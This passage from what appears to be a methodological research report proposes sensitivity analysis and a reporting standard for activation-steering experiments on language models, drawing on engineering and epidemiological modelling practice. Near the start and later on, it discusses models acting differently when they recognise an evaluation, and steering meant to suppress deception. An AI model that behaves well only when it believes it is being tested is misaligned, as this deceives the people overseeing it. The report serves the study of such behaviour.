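| Section sign (Donnelly and colleagues) | 14 datasets, direction of steering | Trained model, tuned layers and strengths | Typical across those datasets, with a known answer |

None of the cases supports the third claim, which would require drawing settings at random from a stated range. The setting most often left untested is steering strength. The analyses of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each use a single strength, near the point where the text starts to break down. The GLM-5 results suggest that a nearby strength could give a different result, and the table of grading vectors shows that a random direction has a much larger effect at 0.3 than at 0.1.

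The evidence shows that some of the Claude models' good behaviour in tests depends on the representations that the researchers inhibited. It does not put an upper limit on misbehaviour in ordinary use, because the steering left some awareness in place and the assessors tried few vectors.

In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may lead it to underestimate the risk of damaging actions in deployment. It also calls for more systematic ways to assess degradation and tune steering strength, which would increase confidence in steering experiments like these.

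## How simulation modellers test and report their models

Epidemiologists, hydrologists and engineers have worked on this problem for decades. They run simulations that turn many uncertain settings into one number, which governments and companies then act on. Their experience shows which checks modellers run when none are required, and which remedies might suit steering experiments.

### How often modellers vary one factor at a time

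Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed what modellers do. They searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They took the 20 most cited articles from each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that other researchers copy influential work. They reviewed 324 articles and discarded those that had no relevant analysis or varied only one factor, which left 280.

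| Type of sensitivity analysis | Share of the 280 articles |
|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 34% |
| Global | 41% |
| Unclear or absent | 25% |

The review's abstract gives the one-at-a-time share as 42%, but its conclusion gives it as "up to 65%". The 42% seems to be the share among analyses of a known type (215 of 512), with an article counted once for each subject area it belongs to. Counting each article only once gives about 45%. The 65% is harder to explain, because even adding all the unclear and absent cases to the 34% gives only 59%.

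Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis only for linear models, and just 7% of the articles they reviewed clearly used a linear model. Their criterion is slightly too strict, because the method also works for nonlinear models without interactions, and some of the analyses they reject may have used such models.

More than 70% of the articles in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. In medicine and economics, many teams drew all their inputs at random to find the range of possible results, then went back to varying one input at a time to rank them. The random runs already contained the information for a global ranking, and plotting the outcome against each input would have given a rough one without further runs. A steering team that has tested randomly drawn configurations can make the same plots.

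The European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency had both called for sensitivity analysis in 2009 guidelines, before any of these articles appeared. Those guidelines cover government assessments, not journal articles, but they suggest that official advice doesn't spread far by itself. Saltelli and colleagues offer several speculative explanations: modelling has no discipline of its own to set standards, many modellers lack statistical training, and an honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range of results.

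### Guidance from the European Commission

The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) gives the current advice for officials who assess proposed EU laws. It recommends a procedure much like the steering audit described earlier, with a probability distribution for every uncertain input. The Commission adds that experts and, where appropriate, stakeholders should help identify the uncertain inputs, and that analysts should consider an extended peer review of the distributions. It warns that one-at-a-time analysis can be "inaccurate or insufficient" but does not forbid it.

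The Commission also ties each analysis to a policy question rather than to a model, so the same model may need a new analysis when it is used for another law. Similarly, each behaviour that steering affects needs its own analysis.

The toolbox includes a real case about biofuels. Growing crops for fuel can push food farming onto forest or grassland, which releases carbon. The Commission used an economic model to estimate these indirect emissions and reran it with randomly drawn inputs to get a range for each crop. The EU directive that followed in 2015 lists an average of 55 grams of CO₂ per megajoule for oil crops, with 90% of the results between 33 and 66. Lawmakers required reports on these emissions but left them out of the test for whether a fuel saves enough carbon to qualify. The toolbox shows the spread of the estimates but gives no sensitivity indices, so readers can't tell which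 inputs caused it.

### Sensitivity indices for an epidemic model

The UK government relied partly on CovidSim, an epidemic model, when it decided how to contain COVID-19 in March 2020. Edeling and colleagues (2021) examined the model's 940 parameters and identified 19 that mattered most. The relative uncertainty in the model's predictions was up to three times as large as that in these 19 inputs. Up to two-thirds of the variation in the predictions came from three of them: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

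These results came too late for the first lockdown, but they would have helped the people planning it by showing that the latent period was worth measuring better and that isolation delays were worth trying to shorten.

The study also found that the predictions fitted the observed data poorly, even after allowing for uncertainty in the parameters. A sensitivity analysis can't fix a model that leaves out something important, and its indices describe only how the model behaves, even if the model represents the epidemic badly.

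### Auditing the choices behind an analysis

A modeller can make a result look more certain by choosing narrow ranges for the inputs, or less certain by choosing wide ones. Saltelli and colleagues note that regulated industries tend to exaggerate uncertainty to discourage regulation, while regulators tend to play it down. Similarly, a developer who wants to show that suppression is reliable has a motive to test a narrow range of coefficients, and a critic has a motive to include unreasonably large ones.

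Sensitivity auditing extends sensitivity analysis to such choices. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, set out its seven rules and apply them to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-old pupils:

| Rule | Question for the auditor | Criticism of PISA |
|---|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Does the model lend false authority to a claim? | Politicians read test scores as a cause of economic growth |
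| Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | What does the model take for granted? | One standard suits every country's curriculum |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Has anyone inflated or hidden the uncertainty? | The organisers report only standard errors, although some countries left out more than 5% of pupils |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Did the modellers test them before critics did? | Calls to test the rankings went unanswered |
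| Aim for transparency | Can outsiders check the work? | Too little of the data is available |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Does the number answer the question that matters to the people affected? | The test treats education as a means to economic growth |
| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Did the modellers vary everything together? | No published ranking shows how far a country's place could move |

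The method applies to "any policy-relevant instance of quantification", not only to simulations, so an auditor could use it on a steering result in a safety report. The sixth rule is especially relevant because a precise estimate of how often a model gives up a password may be calculated correctly but address the wrong question about honesty.

However, the rules set no standard for passing an audit and no point at which to stop, and a determined critic can always find another assumption to question. The PISA audit also presents the critics' case without a reply from the OECD. Sensitivity auditing is probably better for finding untested choices than for deciding whether a result is good enough to use.

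### Matching the evidence to the risk

*Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, is a standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Verification checks that software correctly implements a model, and validation checks the model against reality. ASME requires a model's credibility to match how much a decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.

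In 2026 ASME published a worked example for the tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee. A simulation finds the tray size most likely to fail from repeated loading, and the manufacturer then physically tests that size. An error could lead the manufacturer to test the wrong size, but the decision doesn't rest on the simulation alone. If the simulation replaced the physical test, it would need much stronger support.

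US regulators take the same approach. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends scaling the evidence to the risk, but covers only models built from physics, known mechanisms or other first principles. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft on AI models in decisions about drugs, uses the same two components of risk. According to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility*, influence means how much the AI model's evidence contributes relative to other evidence.

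This idea applies readily to steering. Suppose a steering experiment is the main reason for believing that a model would behave well if it did not recognise a test. The experiment then strongly influences a serious decision, and results from a handful of vectors at one strength are weak support for it. If records of ordinary use also suggest that the model behaves well, the developer relies less on the experiment and can accept weaker evidence from it.

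### NASA's levels of robustness

NASA first developed its standard for simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), or NASA-STD-7009B, rates a model's development on five factors and its results on six, each from 0 to 4. One of the factors is results robustness:

| Level | Parameters whose effect the team has measured | Combinations measured |
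|---|---|---|
| 4 | More than 50%, including most or all of the most influential | Many |
| 3 | 20–50%, including many of the most influential | Some |
| 2 | Less than 20%, including few or none of the most influential | None |
| 1 | None, only estimates from similar problems | None |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | None |

Despite its name, this scale measures how much the team knows about sensitivity, not how stable the result is. A result that changed sign in half of all configurations could still reach level 4 if the team measured the reversals thoroughly.

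The percentages also depend on how finely one divides the parameters. Bajwa and Poesio varied the vector, the coefficient and the test set, which are three of the seven factors (43%) in the function given at the start. Dividing the same experiment into 16 factors, by listing details such as token positions and scoring instructions separately, would lower the share to 19%. Requiring measurements of combinations is more useful, because one-at-a-time analysis can't provide them.

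NASA sets no minimum levels, so each project chooses its own thresholds and reports any shortfall to the decision makers. The project must also give them an estimate of the uncertainty in the results, a description of it in words, or a clear statement that neither is available. If a team uses a model outside the conditions in which it was validated, the results must come with a warning that states which limit the team exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences.

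There is little direct evidence that following the standard makes predictions more accurate. NASA's (2026) handbook on applying the standard supports using a worksheet by citing surgery, where death and complication rates were lower when teams used checklists. This evidence gives reason to expect fewer omissions, but not better models. ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* objects that the charts of NASA's levels show how mature a team's process is. ESRD sells simulation software and so has an interest in the debate, but its objection is sound because a careful process can still produce a prediction too inaccurate for the decision it is meant to inform.

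### Documents for agent-based models

Agent-based models need more description than most, because they simulate many individuals, such as farmers or infected people, who each follow their own rules. A small detail, such as the order in which the individuals act, can change the outcome. In 2006 Volker Grimm and colleagues proposed the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a fixed outline for describing these models:

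- **Overview:** the model's purpose, its individuals and their variables, and the order of events.
- **Design concepts:** how the individuals adapt and interact, where chance enters, and similar principles.
- **Details:** the starting conditions, the input data, and each part of the model in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it.

A bad model can have a perfect ODD description, so modellers use a second document, called TRACE, to record how they tested the model. It covers the problem, the model description, data quality, the reasoning behind the design, code checks, the fit to known data, sensitivity analysis, and comparisons with data not used to build the model. Grimm and colleagues recommend keeping a notebook throughout the project and compiling TRACE from it, since modellers easily forget why they rejected an earlier version.

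Short descriptions of steering experiments also leave out details. For example, two teams that both report "layer 13, coefficient 1" may add the vector at different tokens. A notebook would record the settings that a team tried and dropped before the published experiment. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the reported layer was the first one tested or the best of thirty.

### Multiverse analysis

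Multiverse analysis, a statistical method that Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows more directly how a researcher's choices affect the results. Researchers list the defensible options at each step of an analysis, run every combination and report all the results. Steegen and colleagues applied the method to a study that linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political attitudes. Many combinations that seemed as reasonable as the original study's gave no significant effect.

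Sensitivity analysis of steering results takes little extra work when a choice affects only the scoring. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 requests honestly without steering. With steering, it gives 66 honest replies, 10 dishonest replies and 24 too garbled to understand. These numbers are invented, but the share of garbled replies is close to the 24% that Khan and colleagues filtered out at one layer.

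| Treatment of garbled replies | Honesty rate with steering | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 87% | +27 |
| Count them as failures | 66% | +6 |
| Count them as honest, since they contain no lie | 90% | +30 |

Combining these three rules with four judges would give 12 results from the same 200 replies. But each new layer, feature or coefficient setting requires new text, so a complete multiverse soon takes too much compute, and a random sample of configurations has to replace it.

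Researchers still have to decide which options are defensible. Counting gibberish as honest is hard to justify, and leaving that rule out lowers the median change from 27 points to about 16. A multiverse also gives every combination equal weight unless the researchers choose otherwise, so adding several near-identical options can skew the overall results. It usually shows how far the results spread but not how much each choice contributes to the variance, although researchers can compute first-order and total indices from a complete grid.

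The list of choices may be incomplete. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams found clearly negative effects and others clearly positive ones. The decisions that Breznau and colleagues identified in the teams' work explained less than 5% of the variance in the estimates. Interactions between decisions may account for part of the rest. Even so, a steering team that varies five factors should not assume that those five cover everything another laboratory would do differently.

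### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Sensitivity analysis uses the same mathematics for a flood model and a steered language model, but the factors can mean different things. A parameter in a flood model, such as the roughness of a riverbed, has a true value that nobody knows exactly. The developer chooses a steering coefficient, which has no true value, so variation across coefficients does not represent uncertainty about the world.

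This changes how to read an index. If the roughness of the riverbed has a large first-order index, hydrologists should measure it better. If the coefficient has one, there is nothing to measure, and the developer should tune it. *The future of sensitivity analysis* includes both uses, since it lists decision support, which examines how an outcome depends on the available options, among the purposes of the method. But combining both kinds of factor in one analysis can hide the best option. Suppose steering has these invented effects, in percentage points:

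| | First type of prompt | Second type of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Coefficient 2 | 40 | −10 |

The type of prompt has a total index of 0.99 when all four cells are equally likely, but the developer can still make it irrelevant by setting the coefficient to 1. Choosing the coefficient with the best average effect would lead to 2, which has a slightly higher average (15 instead of 12) but backfires on half of the prompts. It is safer to calculate the mean and the spread over prompts separately for each setting the developer controls.

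The pooled analysis is still right for some claims. If a researcher argues that a feature represents deception, the choice of coefficient is arbitrary, and readers should know whether the conclusion holds at other values.

A steering experiment also has an advantage over most simulations. A river may behave differently from a hydrologist's model of it, but a team that steers the same language model it will deploy is experimenting on the real system, so it doesn't have to check separately whether the equations are right. This may be why NASA's handbook says the agency's standard suits AI that predicts how a real-world system will respond, and may be less applicable to systems such as chatbots.

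The advantage disappears when one model stands in for another. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to mark suspected evaluations in order to show what might happen in a model that hides its awareness without being trained to, which makes the Qwen model a simulation in the engineers' sense. Steering against evaluation awareness raises the same difficulty even on the real model, because the steered model stands in for the unsteered model in a situation that the unsteered model treats as real. Engineers would call this simulation unvalidated.

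A hydrologist can often base the range of rainfall on a long record from the same valley, whereas steering teams mostly use prompts written for tests, and a model may behave differently if it detects that they are tests. NASA's rule would require a warning on any prediction of a model's behaviour in users' conversations that was based on results from templated questions. Even a faithful sample of past conversations might not be enough, because some users will search for prompts on which an intervention fails.

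## What a report on an intervention should state

Engineers and modellers have standard forms for reporting how they tested a simulation, but researchers who steer language models have no agreed form. Since 2024, several groups have proposed parts of one, and their proposals cover success criteria, controls and side effects fairly well. None of the proposals includes a requirement to report first-order and total indices, so this report adds one.

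### What counts as success

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, recommend testing steering in open-ended text and stating which properties the steered text must have for the steering to count as a success. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more corrigible and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when the prompt listed the two answers as options, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

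They also want evaluations to compare steered with unsteered behaviour, allow comparison between behaviours, and account for the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. In one example, they steered the model to be short-sighted and offered it a choice between a car now and a better one in a year. It answered that it would wait, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a 39% probability of being the next word, so another random seed could have reversed this apparent failure.

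One measure of steering separates promoting a behaviour from suppressing its opposite. By this measure, steering towards short-sightedness made far-sighted continuations less likely, but also made short-sighted ones slightly less likely. Similarly, an intervention that reduces lies may not increase honest answers.

"This vector reduces deception" may mean only that adding it lowers the count of deceptive outputs, or that the model uses this direction when it deceives. The second reading is a claim about causes and needs more support. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask authors to state whether a claim is causal and to number the assumptions behind it. For each core assumption, authors should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a finding that would count against it.

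Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on such assumptions. However, the coders saw only the papers' abstracts and basic details, which cannot show what the main text contains. A smaller audit of the main text of ten papers also found no such section, although six papers discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu concede that authors could fill the section with boilerplate. It is harder to fake a statement of the specific finding that would refute the claim, such as "If the steered model also gives away secrets it should keep, the vector does not isolate deception."

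### The range behind a number

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends reporting every average effect with the distributions of inputs and interventions it was averaged over. In one experiment, Asiaee cut a layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256, then made the same internal swaps in the original and the smaller network. The two networks agreed in 99% of cases when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

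The choice of range is partly arbitrary, and so are the sensitivity indices that depend on it. Reporting a single coefficient doesn't avoid the problem, because that is also a range, with one value in it. Asiaee suggests reporting results for several distributions, from weak to strong interventions. A steering team can often do this without generating new text. If it drew relative strengths evenly from 0.05 to 0.25, the configurations below 0.15 are already a random sample of the range from 0.05 to 0.15. The team can report the mean and the rate of sign reversals for both ranges.

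The report should also give the reason for each limit. Readers can check a statement such as "above 0.25, most replies in the pilot were incoherent", and they learn much more from it than from "we followed earlier work".

### Settings tried and dropped

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sorts its choices into those fixed in advance, those selected on a development split, and those analysed afterwards, so readers can see which results a search could have inflated. The researchers chose the layer for every model by a fixed rule, but they chose the strength by a search on one small Qwen model and then reused it.

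*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discloses that the researchers ran all their Gemma experiments at two layers and kept the one with more of the resistance they were studying. They also chose the Llama layer because it gave better results, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias. Publishing the results from both Gemma layers would let readers judge the size of any bias.

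It is easy for a report to omit some of the choices made in computing a steering vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varies whether the activations come from a prompt, an answer or both, and whether the vector uses the last token or an average over the text. Two teams could each report a "mean-difference vector" but differ on both choices.

Preregistration (recording the plan before seeing the results) makes omissions easier to detect. Luo and colleagues fixed their tests in advance and kept every failed or abandoned run. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) fixed three predictions for each replication before generating any text.

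For a deployment decision, it is largely true that users need only one tuned setting to work. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) takes this approach, choosing one strength on a calibration set and keeping it for every later test. Layer and strength are then fixed, so the whole budget can go to varying prompts, templates and judges.

But a test of one setting can't support a claim about the vector in general. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) points out that choosing the best strength for each concept can hide sensitivity to that strength. The developer may also need to know how nearby settings perform, since an update to the model can shift the best setting. The final test should use templates, requests and judges that were not used in any tuning. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, chose strengths using their full set of English evaluation prompts and acknowledge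 that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

### Indices, reversals and the worst result

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) includes sensitivity analysis among ten steps for auditing activation patching. Its example is an imaginary study of a model that flags heart attacks. The study passes checks on its prompts, baselines and reproducibility, but it measures only the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors measure the logit difference instead, several components that had seemed important have little effect or the opposite effect.

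Neither group specifies how to summarise a sensitivity analysis. A first-order and a total index for each factor, with confidence intervals, would do this compactly. The report should also give the variance from interactions between important pairs of factors. For factors $i$ and $j$, this is

$$T_i + T_j - T_{\{i,j\}}$$

where $T_{\{i,j\}}$ is the total index of the two as a group. The group index counts every term that involves either factor, while $T_i + T_j$ counts the terms that involve both twice. The difference is therefore the share of variance from interactions that include both. As in the audit described earlier, the group index takes no new runs.

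Variance-based indices can obscure rare but severe failures. Suppose steering raises honesty by 15 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15, but lowers it by 60 points in one configuration in 1,000. These failures account for only about 2% of the variance, so the indices almost entirely describe ordinary variation. A random sample of 1,024 configurations would include none of the failures 36% of the time. The report should therefore state how often the effect reverses sign, give the exact settings of the worst configuration, and include some of the text the model produced under those settings.

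### What 60 clean configurations rule out

If a share $p$ of configurations fails, the chance that $n$ independent draws all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of the 60 configurations fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. It rises to 7.7% with one failure and 10.1% with two.

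The draws must be independent. Successive steps on a Morris path differ in only one factor, so they do not count as separate draws. In the Sobol design, only the rows of the two original tables count as separate draws.

The team must also fix the number of draws in advance. If the true failure rate is 5%, a sample of 60 has no failures 4.6% of the time. A team that starts a new sample after each failure without reporting it, up to ten samples in all, gets one with no failures 38% of the time. Asiaee describes intervals that stay valid even if the team checks after every run and stops when it likes. Applied here, the simplest version raises the upper bound on the failure rate for 60 configurations with no failures from 5% to about 18%. In experiments, Asiaee's more efficient version needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simple one.

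The bound applies to configurations rather than individual conversations. A configuration can raise average honesty over 100 requests and still produce a serious lie in one of them. A developer would need about 300,000 independent conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 fails.

### Controls and side effects

The report should give the effects of random and shuffled-label directions and, as Luo and colleagues recommend, how closely the shuffled-label directions align with the intended vector. It should also compare steering to prompting with a simple instruction. When Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods and baselines on two Gemma models, no activation-steering method had a stronger effect than their prompting baseline without also causing more side effects.

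When researchers switched from English to four other languages, the intended effect often remained, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant. Side effects therefore need testing over the same range of prompts as the main effect. Perplexity and small versions of standard benchmarks can serve as first tests that take little compute. Perplexity measures how improbable a sample of well-written text is under the steered model. Some increase in perplexity is legitimate, since a model steered away from toxicity should assign toxic text a lower probability.

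In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues report an intervention's success together with coherence, and measure its strength by how far the activation moves rather than by the raw coefficient.

Tasks that the model already handles well are a particularly good test of an intervention. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, a vector meant to help a small Llama model spot contradictions worked perfectly when the researchers applied it only to questions that contained one. On questions without a contradiction, the vector cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. Just raising the logit of the word "contradiction" reproduced the results. The paper's checklist requires results both with and without this selection of questions.

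The table combines these items and gives the basis for each:

| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What counts as success, and whether the effect exists, is typical or holds nearly everywhere | Published for success (Pres and colleagues); strength of claim inferred |
| Assumptions | What the causal reading needs, and what would refute it | Published (Lin and Liu) |
| Range | The populations of prompts and interventions, and their weights | Published (Asiaee) |
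| Factors | Every level, with the reason for choosing it | Published in part (Méloux and colleagues) |
| Search history | Settings fixed, selected, dropped or analysed afterwards | Published (*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*) |
| Sensitivity | First-order and total indices with intervals, and important pairs | Inferred from the call for sensitivity analysis |
| Failures | Rate of sign reversals over configurations, its upper bound, and the worst case | Inferred |
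| Controls | Random and shuffled directions, and a plain instruction | Published (Luo and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) |
| Side effects | Capabilities, text quality and tasks already done well | Published (Yang and colleagues; *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*) |
| New levels | Results on levels of each factor that played no part in tuning | Inferred, from the practice of separate test data |

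### A completed report

The following report is invented. It uses the five-factor design of the audit described earlier, but with a contrastive vector instead of features, so random sets of training examples replace the feature factor.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Steering against the vector typically raises the share of coherent, honest replies by at least 5 percentage points. We do not claim that the model uses this direction to deceive. |
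| Range | One open model with 32 layers; single English questions in which the prompt gives the model a reason to mislead. Long conversations and tool use are outside the range. |
| Factors | 8 layers, evenly spaced from 6 to 27; relative strength from 0.05 to 0.25, drawn evenly; 16 templates; 4 judges; 5 random sets of 200 training pairs |
| Dropped settings | Strengths above 0.25, because most replies in the pilot were incoherent; a vector from 50 pairs, which had an effect of 2 points; one judge that often disagreed with human raters |
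| Average effect | +14 points (95% interval 8 to 20); standard deviation across configurations 9 points |
| Consistency | At least +5 points in 84% of 1,024 random configurations |
| Sign reversals | 61 of 1,024, or 6.0% (95% interval 4.7% to 7.6%); 20% in the two negotiation templates, 4% in the others |
| Worst result | −16 points, at layer 27 and strength 0.24 with a negotiation template |
| Controls | Random directions +3 points; shuffled labels +8; an instruction to be honest +17 |
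| Side effects | 7% of replies incoherent; general knowledge down 1 point; the model revealed passwords it should protect in 31% of tests, compared with 4% unsteered |
| New levels | 60 configurations with new layers, templates and a new judge: average +9 points, 7 reversals (12%, interval 5% to 23%) |

The interval for the average is wide because every configuration uses the same 100 requests. Testing more configurations would not average out an unusual set of requests, so the team must also resample requests and templates when computing the interval.

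The sensitivity indices complete the report, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Factor | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 0.47 (0.39 to 0.55) |
| Strength | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) |
| Layer | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28) | 0.31 (0.25 to 0.37) |
| Judge | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | 0.06 (0.05 to 0.07) |
| Training examples | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |

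Layer and strength have a group index of 0.59, so interactions involving both account for 0.31 + 0.33 − 0.59 = 0.05 of the variance. The team could summarise the result like this:

> Steering against this vector typically made the model more honest across the layers and strengths we tested. The effect depended most on the template and reversed in 6% of configurations. A plain instruction worked at least as well. Steering also made the model worse at keeping legitimate secrets.

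The password result counts against the causal interpretation, because the vector may just make the model more willing to disclose things. The controls also count against it, because more than half of the average effect appears with shuffled labels too, although some of the shuffled vectors will resemble the original.

### The same averages with a large interaction

Now suppose the average, the spread and the rate of reversals stay the same, but layer and strength interact strongly:

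| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Strength | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Layer and strength as a group | | 0.73 |

Interactions involving both factors now account for 0.60 + 0.58 − 0.73 = 0.45 of the variance. The first sentences of the summary have to change:

> Steering against this vector made the model more honest on average, but a strength that worked at one layer often had little effect at another or made the model less honest. These results do not support using one strength at every layer.

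The team should then tune the strength separately for each layer and test each layer, at its tuned strength, on new requests and templates. A report that gave only the average and the rate of reversals would describe both cases identically, even though a developer who moved the vector to another layer would have a very different chance of success in each.

### Prompts nobody has seen

Reporting results separately for each type of prompt lets readers weight them by the mix of prompts they expect from users. In the invented report, negotiation templates make up an eighth of the sample and reverse in 20% of configurations, while the other templates reverse in 4%. A company that expects half of its traffic to involve negotiation should plan for reversals in about 12% of configurations.

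Reweighting works only for types of prompt in the sample. It also doesn't help against users who look for prompts that defeat the intervention, because they can concentrate on the rare cases where it fails. A better measure of the risk from such users is the worst result that a determined team of testers found, reported with the time and methods they used.

### A minimum version and a full version

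The full version would take roughly half a million generations, most of them for the main audit. Many academic groups can't afford that, and it is out of reach for anyone if each "reply" is a long task with tools. A minimum version can still draw configurations at random:

| | Minimum | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 60, all independent | 3,584 in linked tables, including 1,024 independent ones |
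| Controls | One shuffled-label vector in each configuration | Five control directions in 300 configurations |
| Generations | About 17,000 | About 500,000 |
| Sensitivity | Plots of the outcome against each factor | First-order and total indices with intervals |
| New levels | None | 60 further configurations |

Both versions of the report should state the claim, the range of settings over which it holds, any settings the researchers tested but left out, any settings where the effect reversed, the worst result, and the side effects, since most of these take little or no extra computation.

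A team can get some of the benefit of a sensitivity analysis without running more generations. A team that runs 100 prompts with one vector at one strength could instead draw the strength at random for each prompt, so that the average covers the whole range of strengths. The result is less precise about any single strength, so this method suits a general claim better than a deployment decision about one setting.

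The minimum version is enough to decide whether an effect deserves more work, or to reject a claim that the effect holds in nearly all configurations. It may also be enough for low-stakes uses, such as adjusting writing style, where users notice failures and can turn the steering off. Its plots can suggest which factors matter, but 60 configurations are too few to show that a factor is safe to ignore.

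The full version can support a claim that an effect is typical over a stated range, and it can show a developer which factors to tune together and which to hold fixed. As with engineering simulations, the more a decision relies on the evidence, the stronger the evidence has to be. Even 1,024 configurations without a reversal would not justify making steering the only safeguard against dangerous deception, because that result puts no limit on failures in single conversations or on prompts outside the range. A developer who uses steering for this purpose also needs adversarial testing, monitoring after release, and a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the same vector.
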